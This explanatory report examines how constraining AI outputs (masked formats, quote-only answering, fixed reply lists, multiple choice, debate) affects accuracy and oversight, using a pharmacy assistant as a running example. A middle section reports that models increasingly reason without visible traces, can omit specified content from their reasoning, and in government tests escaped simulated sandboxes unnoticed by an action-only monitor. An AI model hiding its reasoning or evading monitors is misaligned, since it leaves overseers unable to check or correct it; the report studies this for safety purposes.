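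The wording of the list matters too. In a small experiment, Nguyen and colleagues asked four models whether film reviews were positive or negative. When the models could output only those two words, they were right 81.6 to 94.8% of the time. The researchers then permitted only ten other words, such as "Enjoyable" and "Disappointing", while the prompt still asked for "Positive" or "Negative". Accuracy fell by 6 to 9 points, although every review still had an acceptable answer on the list. A pharmacy would do well to include its 200 replies in the prompt, so that the prompt doesn't lead the model to produce an answer that the software will block.

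### How much of the loss comes from the prompt

In April 2026, Lee and colleagues measured how much performance models lose when they must answer in a set format. They gave ten models competition mathematics, graduate science questions and logic puzzles, and compared free-form answers with answers in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. The prompt asked for the format, and in some runs a mask also enforced it.

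For the six open-weight models (which anyone can download), the request alone lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and the mask lowered it by another 1.6. Lee and colleagues also found statistically significant effects in 39 of the 72 combinations of model, task and format they tested, and 36 of those 39 showed the effect with the request alone.

The 1.6-point loss doesn't contradict the proof that masking does no harm, because the experiment didn't meet the proof's conditions. The models wrote their reasoning inside the required format, so the mask restricted their reasoning as well as their answers. The scoring was also more forgiving than the proof assumes, because it tried to recover answers from badly formed output.

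The most likely explanation for the larger loss is that models cut their reasoning short when they have to answer in a set format. In 71% of about 110,000 pairs of answers, the one in the set format was shorter. Right answers turned into wrong ones least often when the length hardly changed, and more than 40% of the time when the answer became much shorter or much longer.

Separating answering from formatting recovered most of the loss. Accuracy averaged 6.8 points higher when a model answered freely and then put its answer into the required format in a second call than when it did both in one. Accuracy improved significantly in 42 of the 72 combinations and worsened in 2. The two-call method uses roughly twice as many tokens. Letting the model write a private reasoning trace first gave a larger average gain, 9.2 points, but made 11 combinations significantly worse.

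Three of the newer closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost little or no accuracy when the prompt asked for a format. The one large drop came when an XML mask enforced the format, and GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from 88.9% to 29.5%. It had started filling the answer field with placeholders, such as a statement that it would solve the problem by algebra. The older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7% with the same prompt and mask. Lee and colleagues suspect that the newer model's training had focused on JSON. Their sample of closed models is small, but it shows that structured output doesn't always reduce accuracy.

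A selector that outputs only a number has almost no format to follow, so it should avoid most of this harm if it reasons before selecting. The GPT-5.4 nano result is still a good reason to test each model with the exact mask it will run under.

### Small models and hidden doubt

In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) found much larger losses in small models of the kind that might run on a phone. Three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters did simple arithmetic, logic and tracking tasks. The prompt asked for JSON, and in some runs a mask enforced a format that allowed only the answer. The mask raised the share of well-formed outputs from 61.5% to 100%, but lowered the share with the right answer from 19.7% to 11.0%.

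Most of that drop disappears when only usable answers count. Many of the right answers given without the mask were in malformed JSON that no program could have used. With those answers excluded, the models scored 12.0% without the mask and 11.0% with it. One of the three models, SmolLM2, gave more right answers with the mask.

The result of a calendar test is harder to explain. Qwen2.5-1.5B had to turn 200 requests into calendar entries. Every entry was well-formed both with and without a mask, but the mask cut the share of correct entries from 91.5% to 48.0%. All 104 incorrect entries under the mask had the wrong duration. In one, a request for a 30-minute meeting became a 180-minute entry, which a calendar program would have accepted.

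A mask that works properly removes nothing from an answer that already obeys the rules. Yet at least 87 of the 183 entries that were correct without the mask were wrong with it, so something else probably differed between the runs. Ray's published prompt doesn't list the required field names, but all 200 unmasked entries had them right, which suggests that those runs received extra instructions. Decoding software may also allow only one spacing or order of fields where JSON allows several, and so steer a small model away from the text it would normally write. Ray found that SmolLM2's accuracy changed between two decoding programs. The errors were also concentrated in one field, which looks more like a quirk of the set-up than a general loss of reasoning.

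Ray advises letting the model reason freely and applying the constraint as late as possible. In a smaller study of four models, this approach got 40.7% of answers right, compared with 26.8% when a mask forced the answer straight into a form.

The experiments also show how a mask can conceal failure. In Ray's main test, the mask raised the share of outputs that were well-formed but wrong from 49.5% to 88.9%. With the mask, failures that a program would often have rejected appear instead as well-formed wrong answers.

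The same could happen in the pharmacy. Suppose the model gives 95% of its probability to text such as "I'm not sure", 3% to reply 31 and 2% to reply 117. After masking, reply 31 has 60%, and the customer receives it with no sign of doubt. Reply 200, which promises a call from a pharmacist, helps only if the model picks it. The software could record how much probability the mask removed and call the pharmacist whenever it is high.

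### When the reasoning leaves no trace

Writing out the reasoning helps a model get around the limits of a single pass, but the newest models need it less. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested how hard a mathematics problem models can solve without writing out any steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests. The best of the models AISI had tested earlier could solve only problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes.

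*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (September 2026) covers a wider range of tasks. It estimates that the task length at which the model succeeds half the time without written reasoning is between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. The same team's earlier median forecast was that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028.

These results don't contradict the theorem about TC0. A better model can do more in one pass, but if its number of layers is fixed, some street maps will still be too large for it. Many of the questions people would give a selector are probably well within the limit.

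A selector will probably continue to lose less and less accuracy by choosing without first writing out its reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models reason better without writing as they get better at predicting text, and that some changes to their architecture also help.

It also leaves people with less evidence when they check a choice. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. A selector's output may be a single number, so the reasoning trace could be most of the evidence. If the pharmacy's model picks reply 31 without writing anything, the pharmacist can see the customer's message and the choice, but can't tell whether the model took the warfarin into account.

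Asking the model to write its reasoning anyway may not solve this, because the text can leave out what mattered. In AISI's tests, recent models were better than earlier ones at omitting specified content from their reasoning when told to, though they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. 凤凰网 notes that AISI gave no figures for how often this happens in ordinary use. The Stack quotes OpenAI's documentation for Astra, which describes shorter traces that "often omit or weaken the evidence the monitor needs". In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected.

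Monitoring only a model's actions is a weak substitute for monitoring its reasoning, at least for agents. AISI told models to try to break out of simulated sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with below 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes runs in which the Mythos model refused to try, which made up 64% of all its test runs. A selector has far fewer actions available than these agents had, but each of its choices gives a monitor less to examine.

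The pharmacy could have a separate program read the reasoning trace and either pass or block the choice, so that no customer saw unchecked text. The program would catch the mistake if the model wrote "ibuprofen is fine with warfarin" and then picked reply 31, but not if the model made the same mistake without writing it down.

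## How much question answering survives when every answer must be quoted?

Quoting works well when somebody has already written the answer in a form the reader can use. In a 2024 comparison, about three-quarters of the answers built from quotations got the top mark for usefulness. Most of the rest were too long, left the reader to draw the conclusion, or suited a different reader. A quote-only system can still quote the wrong passage, even though it can't invent text.

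### From question to quotation

Many current systems answer questions by retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Software searches a collection of documents and gives the most relevant passages to a language model, which writes an answer. The model can still add things that aren't in the passages.

VerbatimRAG is an open-source program that answers questions by copying text from documents instead of writing its own. KR Labs' *Verbatim RAG* describes how the program splits documents into chunks, indexes them and retrieves the chunks that best match a question. An extractor then marks the useful spans, and the program returns them word for word with references, sometimes inside a template. The extractor can be a classifier that scores each token for relevance and generates no text.

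A system that may quote any continuous span of a 1,000-word leaflet has 500,500 spans to choose from, and it can turn "do not take with warfarin" into "take with warfarin" by leaving out the first two words. If it must quote whole sentences, a 50-sentence leaflet offers only 1,275 continuous passages, and a pharmacist can in effect read them all by reading the leaflet once.

Even a whole sentence can mislead when quoted out of context. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) describes a user who asked about the right to property in India's constitution. The system quoted a sentence stating that it is a legal right but not a fundamental one. The sentence came from an exam question that asked students which of several statements were correct, so the page offered no support for it. Another user asked who played Jack's mother in the comedy *30 Rock*, and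 the system quoted a sentence about the years "she" had the role. *Concise and Sufficient Sub-Sentence Citations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes the same problem with short citations and addresses it by including the clause that names the subject.

An exact quote can also come from an outdated source, such as old dosing advice. The search may miss the best document, or the extractor may leave out a passage that contradicts the one it quotes.

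### A small classifier that beat larger models

*ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) applied VerbatimRAG to about 114,000 research papers on language technology and measured how well different extractors find the useful parts of a chunk. A language model wrote search queries based on randomly chosen papers, and the program retrieved five chunks for each query. For 20 queries, the researchers went through all 100 chunks and marked the spans that best served the query. They found nothing relevant in 53 chunks.

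The marking took expertise and left room for disagreement. For one query about parsing, the annotators marked a single 92-character sentence in a chunk of 4,700 characters, and about three-quarters of the text in another chunk.

The researchers also trained a 150-million-parameter classifier on about 21,000 examples labelled by a much larger model, Qwen 3.6 35B. The table compares the classifier with some of the large models. Precision is the share of extracted words that the researchers had marked, and recall is the share of marked words that the extractor found. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so a low value for either lowers it.

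| Extractor | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier | 65.4% | 45.4% | 53.6 |
| GLM-5, the best large model | 44.5% | 53.8% | 48.7 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B, which labelled the training data | 39.4% | 57.4% | 46.7 |
| Mistral Small, with a prompt for longer passages | 34.2% | 73.0% | 46.6 |

The classifier did best mainly because it often extracted nothing. It returned no text for 60 of the 100 chunks, compared with 35 for Mistral Small. For example, one query was for the number of downsampled training examples in hate speech detection. A retrieved chunk had plenty of statistics about a hate speech dataset but nothing on downsampling. The classifier returned nothing from it, while four other extractors returned passages.

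An F1 of 53.6 means, roughly, that 35 of every 100 words the user sees are irrelevant and that the system leaves out 55 of every 100 words the researchers wanted. It is not the percentage of questions the system answers. Someone looking up one fact may not mind, if the right sentence is among those shown. Someone reviewing the evidence on a drug would probably be better off with Mistral Small, which finds far more of the relevant text, even though two-thirds of what it returns is irrelevant.

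The score also does not count search failures. The parsing query came from a 1991 paper, but none of the five chunks the program retrieved came from that paper. With only 20 queries and no measure of annotator agreement, a five-point lead could easily change with more data.

### Quotations inside free text

*SEMQA* (2023) introduced a compromise called semi-extractive answering. The model writes its own sentences and puts quoted evidence in brackets so that readers can check it quickly. But the model also generates the bracketed text, so it can misquote.

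*Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Signé, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with three small open models. On one set of medical questions, only 37 to 80% of the bracketed passages matched the source exactly, depending on the model. Some mismatches are harmless, such as "anyone in the general public" where the source has "anyone". But Signé and colleagues are concerned with aircraft maintenance, where mechanics have to follow the exact wording of approved manuals.

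Once the model opens a bracket, the CHyD method masks every token except a closing bracket and those that continue a passage in the source. The share of exact quotations rose to between 98 and 100% on every dataset. The few failures seem to have occurred when the model produced the bracket and the first letter as a single token, so the software didn't detect the start of the quotation. Answers to the medical questions took 6.0 to 6.6 seconds with the mask, compared with 1.6 to 2.5 without it.

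Exact copying, which still leaves the model to decide what to quote, improved correctness much less. On average across four datasets, the share of quotations identical to the reference answer rose from 20.1 to 21.4% for Llama 3.1 and from 24.1 to 28.4% for Mistral-Nemo, but fell from 32.8 to 32.6% for Qwen3.

The guarantee also covers only the text in brackets. In one example, the answer is that "[117]" planes flew commercially without complying with safety rules. The model quoted the number but wrote the rest of the sentence, and it could have put the same number in a false claim. As quotations get shorter, more of the meaning comes from unchecked text.

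For comparison, Signé and colleagues tested DistilBERT, an older and much smaller model that can only select a span of text. It matched the reference answer on 66% of aerospace questions, compared with 40% for the best model using CHyD. DistilBERT may have had an advantage because it was trained on an earlier version of the collection those questions came from. On medical exam questions, where the model had to work out which of several short options was right, it scored 2%, compared with 51% for Qwen3 with CHyD.

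### How useful readers find quoted answers

Worledge and colleagues compared seven systems, ranging from a list of search snippets to freely written answers, on 480 questions. In the quoted answers, GPT-4 joined quotations with a few words of its own, and 82% of the words were quoted. Paid raters scored each answer's usefulness from 1 to 3. They rated quoted answers higher than raw snippets, and rated answers higher still when the system could condense the sources and draw conclusions.

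The researchers then examined samples of the quoted answers to see why some fell short.

| Type of question | Quoted answers below the top mark | Most common faults among those |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web searches | 40 of 131 | Too long (38%) |
| "Explain to a third-grader" | 39 of 141 | Unsuitable style (72%) |
| Questions that combine several facts | 40 of 153 | Too long (63%), no conclusion (53%) |
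| Medical advice | 25 of 129 | Too long (80%) |

When a quoted answer fell short, a condensed rewrite of the same quotations got the top mark 90% of the time. Part of that gain may be noise, because an answer that one rater disliked would tend to score higher on a second rating anyway. The raters judged how useful an answer seemed, without checking whether it was true. A newer model would probably choose better quotations than GPT-4 did, but it still couldn't shorten them or supply a missing conclusion.

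Quoted answers were much easier to check. Rewording them added more than 40% to the time a rater needed to verify a sentence, and some freely written answers took three times as long. When GPT-4 wrote freely and software added citations afterwards, the cited sources fully supported only 43% of sentences. The figure for Google's Gemini was 15% in August and September 2024.

One medical question shows the trade-off. A user asks how often someone with diabetes should check their blood sugar, and the system has articles from WebMD, a health website. The answer is nine quotations totaling about 140 words. The first two come closest to an answer: people with diabetes may need to test throughout the day, and should test as often as their doctor advises. The next three explain how to prick a finger and use the meter, which the user didn't ask about.

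The rewritten answer, in fewer than 70 words, tells the user to test as often as the doctor recommends and to have an A1c blood test at least twice a year. It is easier to read, but it drops the phrase about testing throughout the day, which was the closest thing to a direct answer. It also suggests considering a continuous monitor, whereas the original text only described what happens if a patient chooses one. A reader would have to open the sources to notice either change.

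### Patients' questions about their own records

*Overview of the ArchEHR-QA 2025 Shared Task on Grounded Question Answering* (Soni, Gayen and Demner-Fushman, 2025) describes a contest in which AI systems answered patients' questions using their hospital records. *KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025* (Kovács, Schmitt and Recski, 2025) describes an entry that picks sentences from the record and inserts them into a template that a language model writes for each question. The system scored 42.0 out of 100, against 30.7 for the organizers' baseline, in which Llama 3.3 70B wrote the answers.

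The score averages how well the cited sentences match those that annotators marked and how closely the answer resembles one by a clinician. The quoting system led mostly because it found 57% of the essential sentences, while the baseline found 22%. The baseline was more selective, and 72% of the sentences it cited were essential, compared with 48% for the quoting system.

This is weak evidence for quoting. In *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs* (2025), the newer Llama 4 scored 42.3 on the same kind of task while writing freely. The quoting system's answers also weren't always pure quotation, because a model often shortened them to fit the contest's 75-word limit.

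The template can cause errors too. In one example, the model's template introduced a list of quotations as the reasons for a patient's emergency surgery. The last quotation was exact, but it described how well the wound was healing.

A small classifier did nearly as well as a large model at choosing the sentences, with an overall score of 41.85. This fits the results of Recski and colleagues and suggests that extraction doesn't need a very capable AI.

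### Scripted chatbots

The pharmacy assistant with 200 approved replies belongs to an older tradition. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum built in the 1960s, fitted pieces of the user's sentences into prepared phrases. Later rule-based chatbots followed a script, and retrieval-based ones searched a store of replies for the best match. Many of these chatbots offered mental health support. In *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults*, an early trial of the chatbot Woebot, depression fell more among students who used it for two weeks than among students who received only information.

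Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and User Experience*, compared a rule-based version of Woebot with one that wrote its replies using an early OpenAI model. They randomly assigned 160 adults to one or the other for two weeks. Satisfaction was almost the same, at 24.0 points for the rule-based version and 23.5 for the generative one. But users accepted the chatbot's summary of their problem 98% of the time with the generative version and only 69% with the rule-based one. The trial doesn't show whether the rule-based version's script lacked a suitable description or the program picked the wrong one.

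The researchers reviewed all 2,207 generated replies and found none that broke their safety rules, which covered topics such as diagnosis and medical advice, but they found a few odd ones. When a user reported feeling hungover, the chatbot replied that drinking too much can mean "having a good time and creating memories". A clinician probably wouldn't have approved that line for a script. The researchers worked for Woebot's maker, and the trial was too small to settle which version was better.

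Reviews of many trials don't settle the question either. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* (Feng, Tian and colleagues, 2025) covered 31 trials with teenagers and young adults, of which only three tested generative chatbots. Retrieval-based chatbots had the most reliable effect on depression. Generative ones had the largest effect on distress overall, but their effect on depression was too uncertain to support a conclusion. These comparisons are across separate trials with different participants, and Feng and colleagues rated 25 of the 31 as having a high risk of bias.

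Users were clearer about what they disliked. Of the 14 trials that reported open-ended feedback, 10 recorded complaints about repetitive or rigid conversations, and six about chatbots that couldn't handle unexpected replies. In *It happened to be the perfect thing*, an interview study of 19 users of generative chatbots, people valued feeling deeply understood and being free to use role-play and fiction, little of which a script can offer.

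### Questions that quotation can't answer

Whether a system can answer by quoting depends on both the question and the system's documents. If someone has already published the comparison, translation or simple explanation a reader needs, the system can quote it. Otherwise, the following kinds of question need new text or help from another program.

Some questions require combining figures from several documents. If one trial found a side effect in 12 of 400 patients and another in 30 of 500, the combined rate is 42 of 900, or 4.7%, which appears in neither report. A selector could pick out the four numbers and pass them to a calculator. Conclusions that aren't numerical are harder. When Worledge and colleagues' system was asked whether the directors of two films came from the same country, it gave four relevant quotations but not the answer, "no". Adding "yes" and "no" to the list of options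 would let the system answer, but nobody would have checked that answer against the quotations.

Quotation is also a poor way to state that something is absent. A leaflet that doesn't mention grapefruit juice rarely contains a sentence saying so. The system can offer a fixed reply such as "No relevant passage found", but that only describes the search, which may have missed a passage. Models also often answer when they should give such a reply. About a quarter of Signé and colleagues' aerospace questions had no answer in the text, and the prompt told the models to write "No answer" for these. The published error rates imply that, with CHyD, two of the models answered about 45% of these questions anyway, and the third about 70%.

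A system that may only quote can't translate, because a translation is new text. A customer who reads only Polish therefore can't use an English quotation. The pharmacy could have its leaflets translated and checked in advance so the system could quote the Polish version, but it would have to do this for every language and again after every update.

Matching an explanation to the reader's level raises the same difficulty. When asked to explain the structure of the Episcopal Church to a third-grader, the quoting system returned sentences containing "synodical" and "bicameral". The condensed rewrite described the church as a big team whose members "work together to make sure everyone agrees". A child could understand the rewrite, but the quotations described shared authority and a two-house assembly, neither of which requires everyone to agree.

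Finally, a quotation can state a rule without applying it to a particular person. Suppose a leaflet tells people over 65 with reduced kidney function to take half the usual dose. A customer aged 70 sends in a blood test result and asks how many tablets to take. The system can quote the rule, but the customer still has to know whether the result counts as reduced kidney function and what the usual dose is. A pharmacist could turn the rule into a short program that asks for age and test result, then selects an approved reply. That works for rules somebody has anticipated, and only if the program covers everything that matters, including the customer's other medicines.

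## How well do multiple-choice questions draw out what a model knows?

AI models usually get more questions right when they choose from a list than when they answer in their own words. In a 2026 comparison of six chatbots, the difference was between 11 and 22 percentage points. But some of the extra right answers come from guesses and from clues in the options. When the list has no right answer, even strong models sometimes pick a false one.

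This matters most when an overseer, the person responsible for checking an AI's work, knows less about the subject than the AI does. The pharmacist who wrote the 200 replies already knew the medicine, but an overseer who wants to learn something from an AI has to write the options without knowing which one is right, or whether any of them is.

### Why choosing is easier than answering

Someone who chooses from a list only has to tell the right answer apart from the wrong ones listed with it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes most people a while, but picking the right pair from 83 × 97, 79 × 101, 73 × 111 and 89 × 91 is much easier, because only the first product ends in 1.

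A model can also guess. If it knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses blindly among n options on the rest, its expected score is

k + (1 − k)/n

A model that knows 60% of the answers scores 70% on questions with four options, since it guesses right on a quarter of the other 40%. An overseer who sees a score s on questions with n options can estimate the share of answers the model knows as k = (ns − 1)/(n − 1). This estimate is too high if the model can rule out some of the wrong options. If the same model can always eliminate two of the four, it scores 80%, and the formula gives 73% instead of 60%.

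Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, measured how much models gain from eliminating wrong options. They took several questions about the same passage, put all the options into one list, and asked the model to match each question with its answer. With five four-option questions, the list has 20 entries, and the chance of guessing all five answers falls from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1.9 million. On questions about long texts, Gemini 3.8 Flash dropped only from 95.5% to 92.3%, while the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B dropped from 70.4% to 46.7%. The longer list did not cause these drops, because every model did at least as well as with ordinary multiple choice when the researchers replaced the wrong options with answers to unrelated questions. Strong models seem to recognize most of their answers and to depend less on elimination than weak ones.

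### Clues in the options

Options can give away the answer even to a reader who hasn't seen the question. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option from the options alone.

| Test | Blind guessing | Options without the question |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 25% | 39% |
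| MMLU-Pro (a harder version with ten options) | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 10% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50% | 83% |

One possible clue is that the right answer is the odd one out. Wrong options written by an AI seem to make the right answer easier to guess. GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of the wrong options in MMLU-Pro. The small model scored 61% on an imitation of MMLU that an AI had written from scratch. These results show that the clues exist, but a model that is given the question may not use them. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro when given just the options.

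Clues are a particular problem for an overseer who tests a model on questions with known answers before relying on it for questions with unknown answers. The test contains clues because whoever wrote it knew which option was right and wrote the others to be wrong. An overseer who doesn't know the answer can't leave the same clues, so the model will probably do worse on the real questions than on the test.

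### The same questions with and without options

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots with web search about that day's BBC news. On 850 pairs of answers, the chatbots were right 86.9% of the time with five options and 70 to 71% without them. Without the options, accuracy fell by 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro, 13 for Grok 4 and 22 for the older GPT-4o mini.

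In a related test, the researchers turned off web search and gave chatbots multiple-choice questions about events that had happened after their training. The chatbots still got 51 to 61% right, far above the 20% expected from blind guessing, probably by combining background knowledge with elimination.

Chandak and colleagues found an even larger drop on GPQA Diamond. Without options, models lost more than 20 points, and the best scored about 60%. The ranking also changed, with several open-weight models falling and some of OpenAI's smaller models rising. The six news chatbots, by contrast, kept the same order with and without options. Because rankings can change, an overseer who uses multiple-choice scores to choose between models may pick the wrong one, at least if the task involves writing.

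Options sometimes help legitimately, by showing what kind of answer a question calls for. The answer to "What is aspirin?" could be its use, its chemical family or its history. Chandak and colleagues discarded more than half of their questions, largely because those questions were too vague without the options. The 20-point drop comes from the questions that remained, so vagueness doesn't explain it.

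The multiple-choice score is the relevant one for a selector, because a selector never has to answer in its own words. But the score is a poor guide to what the same model could write, or to how much it knows when nobody has supplied the answer.

Giving a model a list of options can also hide what it knows. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) looks at questions that five fairly small models had answered correctly without options. When given options, the models picked the right one only 52% of the time, and almost all of their wrong picks were better-known names than the right answer. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that, when the options were removed, reasoning models did substantially better on a test about what characters in a story believe. With options, the models often searched for reasons to support one option instead of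 working through the story.

### When the right answer is missing

If a list contains no right answer and no way to decline, a model that can only select has to give a wrong one. Adding "none of the above" is the obvious fix, but models don't use it reliably.

Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the right option from ten-option mathematics questions. They told the models to abstain if no option was right, and that a wrong choice would lose a point but abstaining would not. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced the right answer to 68 medical questions with "None of the other answers". The table also includes a test by Eltahir and colleagues, in which each list had a "none" option.

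| Experiment | Model | Right when the answer was listed | Chose a false option when it was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Jung, mathematics | GPT-5 | 98.3% | 11.6% |
| Kim and Jung, mathematics | Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 20.7% |
| Kim and Jung, mixed subjects | GPT-5-mini | 94.0% | 46.5% |
| Bedi and colleagues, medicine | DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 16.2% |
| Bedi and colleagues, medicine | o3-mini | 95.6% | 20.6% |
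| Eltahir and colleagues, long texts | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.5% | 10.3% |

Most of these errors aren't explained by a lack of knowledge. When Kim and Jung counted only questions that a model had answered correctly in all three earlier runs, GPT-5 still chose a false option 10.2% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 19.4%.

Models used to be worse at recognising when none of the listed answers was right. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, tested 28 models and found that performance dropped by 30 to 50% when "None of the above" was the right answer, though the drop was much smaller in mathematics. Tam and colleagues suggest that a model solving a mathematics problem works out the answer first and then finds that it isn't listed, whereas in a subject such as business ethics it has to compare the options with one another, and one of them will always look best.

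The plausibility of the wrong options also matters. In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026), models chose "none of the above" 93 to 100% of the time when the other options were random. On European Court of Human Rights cases, with each case's own wrong options, they chose it only 7 to 37% of the time. An overseer's honest guesses are likely to be more like these case-specific options than random ones.

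A model's confidence may not reveal that the right answer is missing from the options. *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) finds that six models answering questions about videos were nearly as confident after the right answer was removed as they were before.

Clear instructions help. When Kim and Jung warned the models that the list might not contain a right answer, Gemini 3.0 Flash's false choices on questions it could reliably solve fell from 31.2% to 9.1%. Changing the penalty for a wrong choice made little difference.

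However, a model that declines more readily may also reject right answers. In the test by Eltahir and colleagues, Gemini 3.6 Flash chose "none" on 27% of the questions whose answer was on the list. Tam and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to use "None of the above", which raised its accuracy from 28.5% to 57.7% when that was the right choice but lowered it from 64.1% to 54.7% when it wasn't. For the pharmacy, choosing a false reply is worse than rejecting a right one, because a false reply could injure someone, while an unnecessary call from a pharmacist takes a few minutes.

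### The order of the options

Some models change their answer when the same options appear in a different order. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, asked models the same MMLU questions several times, rotating the options so that each appeared once in every position. GPT-4.1 mini changed its choice on 20% of the questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 on 23% and the small Llama-3.1-8B on 55%.

Shuffling affects strong reasoning models much less. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026), GPT-5 correctly answered 98.8% of 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test in the original order and 98.7% after shuffling. Shuffling changed whether the answer was right on about 0.5% of the questions for GPT-5 and 25 to 30% for two small models.

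The overseer can detect errors without knowing the answers by rotating the options and checking whether the model's choice changes. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) gives a simple bound on how often it can change. Suppose a model answers each question K times, once for each rotation of its K options. If its choice changes, at least one of those K answers must be wrong, because only one option is right. The share of questions on which the choice changes is therefore at most K × (1 − A), where A is the model's accuracy over all the answers.

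The bound also implies a minimum error rate. If a model changes its choice on 40% of four-option questions, at least 10% of its answers must be wrong. The actual error rate could be much higher, because a model can pick the same wrong option every time.

Combining the answers from different orders has the same weakness. Ok and colleagues tested a method that combines the model's probabilities for one order with those for the reverse. It removed about a third of the changes, but partly by settling on a wrong option.

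The model could also draft a private answer before it sees the options, then match the draft to the list. Hanna and Feng found that this made GPT-4.1 mini's choices steadier without significantly changing its accuracy, but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MMLU by about 6 points. A draft that matches none of the options would be a useful warning to an overseer that the answer may be missing.

If another AI writes the options, software should shuffle them. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) finds that models put the right answer in some positions more often than others, and rarely in position D, so the position can be a clue.

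### Choosing between two answers with a stronger model's help

So far the AI has done the choosing, but a less informed judge can also choose between arguments supplied by stronger AIs. In debate, which AI safety researchers proposed in 2018, two AIs argue for opposing answers and a person or weaker AI decides between them. The researchers hoped that a false claim would be easier to expose than to defend.

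*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this on little-known scientific and technical topics, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). For each question, the researchers wrote one true statement and one false one. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated. One defended the true statement and the other the false one, each in three turns of up to 100 words. The judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate.

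Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is still not far above chance. They started below 50% partly because the researchers had deliberately included many people with false beliefs about the topic. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. When there was only one adviser, who argued for a false statement half the time, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

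AI judges benefited less consistently from debate. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%. That drop could be due to chance.

An earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), reports a similar pattern for claims about COVID-19. Human judges' accuracy rose 6.9 points with debate, to 70.1%, and fell 1.3 points with a single adviser.

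In experiments with assigned answers, somebody has already made sure that one of the two answers is right. If both of Carro's statements had been false, the winning debater would still have led the judge to a false belief. The results therefore show how well debate helps people recognize a right answer they are given, but they don't show that debate can find one.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) removed this advantage in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. A stronger model wrote its own solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. The judge's score was the average of its accuracy on right solutions and its accuracy on wrong ones. Compared with hearing only from the model that wrote the solution, adding a critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models and made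 no difference for the other two. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. Further rounds of argument after the first critique added almost nothing.

The judge in this experiment chose between "correct" and "incorrect", one of which always applies. Writing those two options didn't require knowing the solution. But an author produced the solution, so the system as a whole was no longer limited to selecting.

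### Writing a list without knowing the answer

An overseer's main difficulty is that writing good options takes much of the knowledge the question is meant to obtain. Suppose a hospital asks an AI why patients on one ward keep catching the same infection. The staff list everything they can think of, including unwashed hands, the air ducts and a sink, but the real source is contaminated ultrasound gel. The AI can at best choose "none of these", which tells the staff that their guesses are wrong but not what to look for. Someone would have to suspect the gel already to put it on the list, and that person could have it tested without asking the AI.

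The difficulty is much smaller when the overseer can list every possible answer without knowing which is right. For example, a programmer can ask which line of a program contains the bug, and a chemist can ask which element is contaminating a sample.

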